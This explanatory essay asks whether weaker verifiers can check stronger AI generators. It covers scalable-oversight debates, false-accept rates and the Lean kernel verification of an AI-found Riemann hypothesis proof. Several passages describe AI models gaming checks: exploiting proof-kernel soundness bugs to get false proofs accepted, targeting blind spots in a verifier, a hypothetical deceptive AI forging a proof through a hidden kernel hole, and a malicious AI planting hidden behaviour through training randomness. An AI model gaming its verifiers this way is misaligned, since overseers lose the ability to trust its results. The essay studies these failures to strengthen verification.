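# Can a Weaker Verifier Check a Stronger Generator?

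## The claim that checking stays possible as generators improve

Some problems take a long time to solve but very little time to check. A hard sudoku can take an afternoon to solve, but a child can check the finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Factoring, which means splitting a number into the primes that multiply to it, has the same gap on a much larger scale. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and claimed that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a well-known list of factoring challenges. Lu said almost nothing about the method. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* (2026), that hardly mattered for the check, because anyone could divide RSA-260 by Lu's number and see whether there was a remainder.

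Later that month, Stephen Weis factored a longer challenge number with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the 270-digit number and its two prime factors. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. Checking them takes one multiplication, and the last three digits can be checked by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

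Multiplying the factors together would check a far more capable solver's answer just as well, whether it was right or wrong. It is much less clear whether the other work AI models do can be checked so easily, because no single calculation shows whether a code base is safe or a research result is right. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, drew this worry as a graph in his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One line shows the difficulty of the tasks that models can do, which rises with AI progress. The other shows the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which does not. Past the point where the lines cross, people approve work they cannot judge. Methods for supervising models beyond that point are called scalable oversight, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses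 the term for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people.

### What a verifier can get wrong

The *generator* is the system, usually an AI model, that produces an answer, a proof or a program. The *verifier* accepts or rejects that output, and can be a program, a test suite, a second model or a person. A verifier is *sound* if it rejects wrong outputs, no matter what produced them. It is *complete* if it accepts correct outputs, at least when the generator presents them suitably. Presentation matters because a verifier can stay sound by rejecting everything it cannot follow, including some correct work.

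Multiplying two factors is both sound and complete. Few other checks are, so researchers measure two rates. The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *true-accept rate* is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. What an acceptance is worth depends on both rates and also on the generator. If the generator is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts correct outputs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

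f(1 − a) / (f(1 − a) + ta)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct outputs (t = 0.9) and 10 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.1). If the generator is right 20 percent of the time, 31 percent of accepted outputs are wrong. If it is right 80 percent of the time, fewer than 3 percent are wrong, so a better generator makes the same verifier look better. But suppose the better generator's remaining mistakes are subtle, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of them. Then 20 percent of accepted outputs are wrong, the same as without checking. The verifier no longer distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones, yet someone who tracked only the accuracy of accepted outputs would have seen it rise from 69 to 80 percent.

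A verifier can also work perfectly and still accept a useless output. It checks the output against a *specification*, an explicit statement of what the output must satisfy, which may differ from what people want. For factoring, the specification might be "two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is this number". Without the words "both greater than 1", a sound check would accept 1 and the number itself.

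*Coverage* is how much of the specified or intended behaviour the verifier examines. The envelope calculation above covers three of 270 digits. It works fairly well against careless mistakes, since two odd numbers picked at random would pass about once in 600 tries. But it is useless against a generator that can target the digits the verifier compares, because any pair of numbers ending in 919 and 489 will pass.

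### Three meanings of "independent"

People often say that a check should be independent, and they can mean quite different things by it.

*Independence of capability* means that the false-accept rate does not rise as the generator becomes more capable. Full multiplication has this property, but the three-digit check does not, because a generator capable enough to detect the shortcut can get a wrong answer accepted every time.

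*Independence of errors* means that the verifier is no more likely to miss a mistake because this generator made it or because other verifiers missed it. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook lack this independence, so they will mark each other's wrong answers as right. A reader commenting on Leike's January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that AI research would lose this source of correction if the field were staffed by copies of one model or a few closely related ones.

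*Separation* means the generator can neither alter the verifier nor obtain its hidden answers. A coding agent with permission to edit the tests used to grade it lacks this separation.

A check can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, a model that grades an identical copy's work through a sealed channel is completely separated from that copy, but the two may still share every blind spot.

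### The case for the claim

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). At the time, OpenAI planned to have AI models do much of the alignment research while people concentrated on judging the results. The plan saves effort only if judging is easier than doing, and Leike argued that "evaluation is easier than generation" holds very widely. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Companies spend far less effort assessing employees than the employees spend on their jobs, and if those assessments carried no information, companies that skipped them would do better than the rest.

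Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Separate committees judging the same papers still agreed on acceptance or rejection 77 percent of the time. This supports the claim less than it appears to, because if a conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, as NeurIPS does, two committees choosing at random would agree on about 62 percent of them. Agreement is also poor evidence of correctness, because reviewers with the same training can overlook the same flaw.

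Leike did not claim that any of this proves alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But he argued that if it were no easier, purely human research would also be in trouble, because a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it was one.

The essay also gives several examples that support the opposing view. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Hashing a picture of a dog, which irreversibly scrambles it into a short string of data, is easy, but telling whether a given string came from a dog picture is very hard. Inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In Leike's example, a malicious AI writes training code that plants a hidden behaviour in a model merely by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who does not know the trick will miss it. If code might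 be dangerous to run, the reviewer cannot use the easiest test, which is to run it, and rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

In the 2023 talk, Leike proposed a way to extend human judgement. Finding a bug in a large code base is hard, but confirming one is much easier once somebody has pointed out the line and the input that triggers it. So people could train an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided, use it to judge harder tasks, train a second assistant on those, and so on. Leike acknowledged that the weak point is knowing when to trust the assistant. A model that is better than its supervisors at identifying which tasks they can really check could behave well only on those.

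Jason Wei, another AI researcher, gave the idea a form that has more to do with training than with oversight. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed as a law that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. The five properties that make a task verifiable are:

- an objective truth about which solutions are good
- a check that takes seconds
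- the ability to check many solutions at once
- low noise, meaning that the check tracks the quality of the solution closely
- a continuous score, so that one solution can rank above another

Wei thought that some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy takes years, far longer than proposing it. But people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and test cases with ample coverage let a reviewer check code without reading it.

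The law predicts what AI will become good at, and the record of solved benchmarks since then fits it well. It gives less reason to think that the verdicts will stay trustworthy. A check that closely tracks quality across ordinary solutions can stop doing so once a model has had millions of attempts at finding what the check accepts, as happens with the three-digit test. Another of Wei's examples is that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website works. That is true of the pages the layperson clicks on, but clicking through them doesn't show whether the site leaks passwords.

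### The case against

In December 2022, the same month as Leike's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short reply to the general principle. It begins with NP, an example from computer science that optimists like to cite. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. For a sudoku, the completed grid is the certificate that a solution exists.

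Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly even though their certificates can be checked quickly. Leike had cited this belief in support. Wentworth objected that NP, by definition, contains only problems that are easy to verify. The conjecture therefore means only that, among problems that are easy to verify, verification is easier than generation, which Wentworth called "rather a less impressive claim". The conjecture gives no reason to expect that a problem outside NP, such as judging a research plan, has a certificate.

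The conjecture that P ≠ NP is still open. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96 percent on 24 November 2026, up a point after AI models proved an algebraic analogue of it. However, the reliability of checking depends little on whether the conjecture is true, because it concerns how hard it is to find solutions, and certificates would remain checkable even if finding them turned out to be easy. Factoring may yet turn out to be easy. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on 2 December that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, without saying which. Even if factoring became easy, multiplication would still catch every wrong factor.

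Wentworth then gave a problem in which generating is easier than verifying. A generator asked for a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, can write one that prints a single word and ends. But no verifier can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program halts.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt. The University of Washington's *Halting Problem* gives a proof that fits on a slide. If such a tester existed, it could be used to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the tester to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If the tester's answer is yes, Contrary loops forever; if the answer is no, it halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the tester predicts, so the tester is wrong and cannot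 exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, showing that no single procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs. The limit applies to the general case, as the programming newsletter Computer Things points out, and particular programs can be easy to settle.

### Certificates and adversaries

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the training of models on human feedback, answered in the comments that someone who delegates a task never needs to be able to check every possible answer. A helper asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall might bring one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, which would take special instruments to measure. The sensible response is to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a generator asked for a halting program might submit one that searches for a contradiction in the standard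 axioms of arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The person who asked can say "try again" without working out whether the program halts.

Another commenter made the point in terms of proof. The generator in Wentworth's example supplied a program but no evidence that it halts. A cooperative generator can attach a proof, for instance by pointing out that the program's only loop starts a counter at 1,000, lowers it by one on each pass and ends when it reaches zero. The verifier then checks that argument and doesn't have to decide whether arbitrary programs halt. If the argument is too hard to follow, the verifier returns the program to the generator. The same approach works for Leike's dog picture, since anyone can hash the original picture again and compare the results if the generator supplies it.

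Computer science supports this reply up to a point. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements already supplied. It also proves a version of Rice's theorem that covers both tasks, so a certificate does not remove every limit. The verifier gives up completeness, which means it will reject some correct programs. Many website operators have long made the same trade by accepting only a simpler markup from strangers instead of raw HTML, the language of web pages, because harmless and harmful HTML are hard to tell apart.

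Wentworth replied that asking again works against borderline cases that arise by accident. But a verifier must handle every input it might receive, and an adversary can search for ones "which will fool not only my verifier, but myself". Such an output would not look borderline, so nobody would send it back. Wentworth applied the same reasoning to the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that fraud is easy to catch only if catching some of it is enough. By contrast, Wentworth held that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

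Christiano accepted much of this but denied that it mattered for delegating work to AI, where a "meaningful probability of being caught" would be enough. A verifier that catches 30 percent of bad outputs will miss ten in a row less than 3 percent of the time, so it will soon catch a model that misbehaves often. However, this calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If the generator has found a blind spot in the verifier, all ten bad outputs get through. A 30 percent catch rate is also too low when a single bad output is enough to do the damage, because the verifier will miss that output 70 percent of the time.

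Christiano's second defence, which Leike's assistants rely on, was that a correct claim that code has a security hole is usually easy to confirm, even though it may be extremely hard to tell whether the code has one. Christiano had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the trick once someone pointed it out. A sceptic in the thread answered that the lack of examples of flaws too subtle to recognize proves little, because no one would notice such examples. Christiano replied that one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and that in software a successful attack proves the flaw is real.

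That reply is persuasive about confirming flaws, but it leaves open another commenter's objection that a system that keeps finding problems never establishes that none remain. An input that triggers a bug is a natural certificate that the program has one, whereas the claim that a program has no bugs covers all inputs and in general has no short certificate. A formal proof can supply one if somebody can write down precisely what counts as a bug.

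Training makes the verifier's job harder even when nobody intends to deceive. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter objected that selecting research proposals because they look promising to a human reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall, partly because people could still read and understand what models produced. But he also reported that a good part of a year's work on scalable oversight had brought little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, and he described improving models beyond human understanding as "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at".

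Both camps can agree that a weaker verifier can check a stronger generator under some conditions, but they differ over how often those conditions hold. The checking program has to be sound, and in November 2026 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about prime numbers, relied heavily on one such program. The specification has to capture what people want, or a flawless check will certify the wrong statement. The checks have to cover the places where the errors are, which is a persistent problem for the test suites that grade coding agents. The false-accept rate has to stay low even when a model is trained to produce whatever a fixed checker accepts. If the verifier is a language model, its errors must not multiply as the generator gets stronger, and if a panel of models does the judging, they must not all miss the same mistakes. Where a verifier cannot manage alone, the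 generator may be able to help by writing solutions that a weaker reader can follow, or by debating another strong model in front of a weaker judge.

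## The computer check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The points where ζ(s) = 0, called its zeros, determine how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2.

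A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture usually writes a paper, which other experts spend months reading. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge instead provided only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check every step. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Yet one day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Nobody had understood the proof by then (KIberblick, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026), so the maintainers' confidence came from programs.

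### What the kernel does

Lean is a proof assistant. People or AI models use it to write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Most of the software makes this writing easier by filling in details that the author left out and searching for routine steps. Nobody has to trust that part, because Lean turns each finished proof into a single expression, a *proof term*, and passes it to the *kernel*, a much smaller program that checks whether the proof is valid. *Lean*, an MIT lecture by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

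The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as an ordinary programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "whole number". A proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Here is a complete Lean proof that implications can be chained:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (f : p → q) (g : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun h => g (f h)
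```

The first line sets out the theorem. Given any three statements p, q and r, a proof f that p implies q, and a proof g that q implies r, it claims that p implies r. The second line is the proof, a function that takes a proof h of p, applies f to it and then applies g to the result. The kernel checks it as follows:

1. The function takes an input h, which is a proof of p.
2. f needs a proof of p, and h is one, so f h is a proof of q.
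3. g needs a proof of q, and f h is one, so g (f h) is a proof of r.
4. The whole function therefore turns a proof of p into a proof of r. Its type is p → r, which matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts it.

If the author had written f (g h) by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the proof at g, because g requires a proof of q and h is a proof of p. Other steps involve calculation. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel calculates both sides and compares them.

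Somebody had to work out that applying f and then g would lead from p to r, but checking it takes no insight, only matching types. Similarly, you can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, without knowing how to find them. A longer proof has more steps to check, but each theorem can use earlier ones by name, so the kernel only has to deal with one piece at a time.

It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Soundness means that if a statement does not follow from the axioms, the kernel will not accept any proof term for it. A correct kernel therefore has a false-accept rate of zero whether the proof comes from a student, a professor or an AI model far more capable than either, so it has independence of capability. The tradeoff is less completeness, since the kernel rejects any argument with a gap, even one that a mathematician would fill at a glance. The generator has to write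 out all the missing steps, which is one reason formal proofs are so long.

### Buzzard's four questions

Even with a perfect kernel, "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it appears to. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained why on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers the month before, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and people disagreed about how much that code proved. Buzzard proposed asking four questions:

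1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem as mathematicians state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid?

The second question can be hard to answer, as Buzzard had learned when Anthropic asked for an opinion on its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. Because AI-generated code could in theory delete files, Buzzard put the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and soon ran out of memory. Buzzard would not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

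Compiling is still not enough to answer the fourth question. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, which is useful for automating proofs. But those programs run in the same process as the kernel, so the verifier is not separate from the generator, and a malicious program can interfere with the kernel. The remedy is to export the finished proof as a data file that contains no code and check it with a kernel running on its own.

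The website Artificial Wasteland checked 26 Lean files behind its own claims in a similar way. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26, but that there were faults outside the proofs: two of the files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### The check, step by step

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began publishing results on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists what had finished by 22:05 UTC that day.

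All 175,187 files, or modules, in the library had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. Dozens of other people later compiled the library and got the same export file.

Sutherland then audited the axioms. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, and Lean lets authors declare new ones. Anybody could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would have no objection. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and this list also exposes any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Alpöge's theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms:

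- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any type that has one
- `Quot.sound`: when mathematicians group related objects together, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, objects in the same group become equal

A dishonest author could also alter Mathlib itself, for instance by changing the definition of the zeta function to one that makes the hypothesis easy to prove. So Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 from libraries that Mathlib needs, with the official copies and found that they matched byte for byte.

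Next came the kernels. Lean has an official kernel, written in C++, and other programmers have written their own. Some of them went through the compiled modules one at a time, and others read the exported proof, which takes up 62 gigabytes when unpacked. By 22:05 UTC, the results were:

| Kernel | What it is | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | the official kernel, rerun on every module | accepted all 175,187 | finished about 18:17 |
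| nanoda | a kernel written separately in Rust | accepted the full export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest build | a kernel with a proof of its own soundness | accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the export | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | a version of the official kernel rewritten in Lean | accepted all 175,187 modules | finished about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron, older builds | the versions that came with Lean 4.36.0 | declined to check the export | – |
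| official kernel | run on the export | still running | – |

Two entries are failures of completeness and are not evidence against the proof. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The older builds of con-leche and con-ron declined because they did not support one kind of definition that appears in the proof. Such failures do no harm as long as nobody mistakes "could not check" for "found an error". By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several kernels by other contributors had all checked the export.

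That left the comparison of statements. The Riemann hypothesis already had a definition in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so Alpöge had no opportunity to word it to suit the proof. In ordinary notation, it is the claim that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The definition includes the condition s ≠ 1 because Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it is mathematically undefined. Mathlib does this because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

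To compare the statements, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement without a proof. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a tool called comparator takes such a file, the "solution" and a list of permitted axioms, and checks that the theorem is the same in both files. Con-leche has its own, separately written version of this comparison. Both tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Sutherland's run also covered four further theorems, including the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. The comparison cannot show that Mathlib's statement captures what Riemann meant, but a mathematician can judge that by reading one line and the definition of zeta behind it.

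Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that Claude had found. Nobody has to take the results on trust, though, because Sutherland also published the files, digital fingerprints to confirm that a download is intact, and the commands to run. On a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 processor threads, the fastest check takes under four minutes.

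### Two kernels accept a false proof

All this assumes that the kernels are correct, and in the summer of 2026 several of them were not. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had found a starting number that fails to reach 1.

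Kumar had not found one either. The official kernel accepted the proof because of a bug, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main outside kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False, a statement that is never true. Anything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

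de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how two kernels came to make the same mistake. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, found that the bugs were unrelated. The official kernel left one part of a certain kind of definition unchecked. Nanoda did check that part, but it failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. The false proof placed an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept exactly where the official kernel did not look. Somebody had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and its developers had fixed it a week before the report of the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

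Exporting the proof would not have helped, because the kernel gave the wrong result even with full separation. According to the notes that Lean (2026) published with the fix, the bug could be exploited even when using comparator.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that users must keep both kernels up to date. Lean's developers had already argued for using several kernels in slides from June, before the incident, because disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026). This argument depends on the kernels being independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, which is unsurprising because its handling of these definitions is a direct port. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, describes it as "not really an independent implementation".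 A second kernel written from scratch protects against far more bugs than a translation of the first.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find, when the first one breaks down, that the spare does not work either.

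Paulson's main complaint was that Lean's kernel does too much. A kernel can start from a few basic principles, and developers can then derive more complicated kinds of definition from them as ordinary theorems. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the derivation cannot make the kernel accept something false, because the kernel checks the derivation too. Lean builds these kinds of definition into the kernel, where a mistake can make it accept something false. Paulson acknowledged that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

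### The bug hunt

Bugs found soon afterwards in Lean's kernel answer part of Paulson's complaint about second checkers. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, which found more bugs. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. The bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone was relying on, but they show that a second kernel can reject what the first would have accepted.

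Selsam's later finds were more mixed. In notes from September, Lean (2026) describes three further routes to a proof of False, all of which Selsam had found in August with OpenAI's internal models:

- The official kernel stored its answers about which expressions are equal and combined them in such a way that an answer could depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two different false proofs from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.
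- The kernel skipped a safeguard when it met a certain kind of malformed expression. Nanoda accepted this false proof too. The developers believed that lean4lean did not have the bug.
- A counter in the software that Lean programs run on could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. Nanoda does not use that software, so the bug did not affect it.

All three routes required a deliberately constructed input, so the kernel's record depends on who writes the proofs. For decades, nearly everyone who used proof assistants was trying to prove something true, and an honest author almost never triggers such a bug by accident. An AI model trained to get proofs accepted might search for one, and the models of 2026 were good at finding them. The argument that soundness does not depend on the generator is right for a kernel without bugs, but a more capable generator is more likely to find the bugs in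 a real kernel, so the false-accept rate can rise with the generator's capability.

An AI agent told to prove a theorem might quietly exploit a kernel bug instead, but so far nobody seems to have seen this happen unprompted. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and is well placed to hear of such cases, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not yet having seen an agent try this unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look as if one had. However, nobody would have recognized an exploit that every kernel accepted.

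However, such an exploit might not stay hidden forever. Formal proofs remain available after they are checked, so anyone can rerun them when developers repair a kernel, and a proof that relied on the repaired bug will then fail. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1, which already included fixes for the three August bugs (Lean, 2026).

### Kernels with a proof of their own soundness

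Fixing bugs could not rule out more of them, so Breitner wanted a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years but had not finished it.

Breitner's first attempt, which began on 30 July, was a modified nanoda that justified each of its steps in set theory as it went along. The idea is to translate every Lean type t into a set, written [t], and every expression e into a mathematical object, written [e]. Whenever the kernel concludes that e has type t, it must also prove that

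[e] ∈ [t]

The extra bookkeeping made the program too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up after a few weeks. But the work produced a useful tool, lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds Lean's complicated kinds of definition from a few basic ones and proves that the results behave correctly. This is close to what Paulson had recommended, and the tool caught both false proofs the OpenAI agent had built from the stored answers.

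A single proof covers everything that the kernel that followed, con-leche, could ever accept, so con-leche does not have to justify each step as it runs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) states the result that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This rules out a proof of False. False is the type with no proofs, so its translation into set theory is the empty set. If con-leche accepted an expression e as a proof of False, then its translation, [e], would be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

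The result rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, the kind behind the Collatz "disproof". It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might itself contain a contradiction, which would make even a correctly programmed kernel unsound. On the whole of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its soundness, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The official kernel checked the soundness proof. This looks circular in two ways. Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote a program that certifies it. Con-leche was built because of bugs in the official kernel, but the check of its soundness proof relies on that same kernel.

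Claude's authorship weakens the check very little, because a kernel has checked every step of Claude's argument that con-leche is sound. Readers don't have to take that argument on trust, just as they don't have to trust Claude's argument for the Riemann hypothesis. They do have to read the statement of the soundness theorem themselves, but it is far shorter than the proof.

The reliance on the official kernel is a more serious weakness. If that kernel still has a soundness bug, its approval of con-leche's proof is no longer a guarantee, so we cannot be more certain of con-leche than of the kernel that approved it. But the approval would be wrong only if con-leche's soundness proof triggered such a bug. The August bugs needed specially constructed inputs, which a proof not designed to exploit them is very unlikely to contain by chance. Other kernels can also check the soundness proof, since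 it is an ordinary Lean proof. Even if the soundness proof were worthless, con-leche would still be one more kernel that a false proof had to pass.

In the worst case, an AI model that set out to deceive could leave a hole in con-leche, hide it by exploiting a bug in the official kernel, and then use the hole to forge a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The soundness proof offers little protection against this. But the forged proof would also have to pass two other checkers, nanoda, by the programmer Chris Bailey, and lean4lean, by Carneiro, so the conclusion that the Riemann proof is valid does not rest on con-leche alone.

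Two assumptions remain even if nobody is trying to deceive. The first, which worries few mathematicians, is that the set theory used in the soundness proof is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

The other assumption is that the computer runs con-leche as written. The proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but not the compiler that turns it into machine code or the software that handles its memory and large numbers. The overflowing counter in August was a fault of this kind. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler could cause con-leche to accept an invalid proof, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault, so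 con-ron would probably reject that proof.

Length may be a bigger practical problem than soundness. Checking a proof takes no insight, but a kernel still has to process every line, and AI models can write proofs much faster than people can. In October 2026 de Moura counted 2.5 million lines in Mathlib, which took years of human work, and more than 50 million in the code for a single result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem. People were already proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura wrote that the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to that size. Lean's developers were working on more compact export files and a way for outside kernels to check a large library piece by piece.

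## Proofs and programs that passed a check of the wrong statement

A kernel shows that a statement follows from the axioms, but somebody else has to make sure that it is the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated the difference with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For example, 20 = 3 + 17. To keep things simple, Karazoupis started at 6 and allowed only odd primes. The intended claim is then that for every even n from 6 upwards there are odd primes p and q with

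p + q = n

Karazoupis deliberately submitted a slightly different equation to Lean:

(p + q) − n = 0

The two equations are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not in Lean, because p, q and n are natural numbers and Lean's natural-number subtraction stops at zero. Lean has to assign some value to 6 − 20, just as Mathlib has to assign one to the zeta function at 1, and Lean assigns 0. The second equation therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n. The pair (3, 3) satisfies it for every even n from 6 upwards, including n = 20, where 6 − 20 = 0, so Karazoupis only had to supply that pair to prove the theorem.

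The proof used the standard definitions of primes and arithmetic and added no axioms. Comparator Live, a service that compares statements and runs several kernels, reported that all six of its kernel checks had accepted the proof. This result was correct because the statement is true. But when Karazoupis tested the pair 3 and 3 with ordinary integers on 999,998 even numbers, it gave the correct sum only for 6. More kernels would not have helped, however different their code, because they would all have checked the same statement. Comparing the proof with a trusted challenge file does not help either if that file contains the wrong equation.

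A specification is *complete* if it rules out every output that people would reject. (This is different from the completeness of a verifier, which is about accepting correct outputs.) For a theorem, the formal statement must imply the intended one, so it can be stronger but not weaker. For a sorting program, "the output is in ascending order" is an incomplete specification, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

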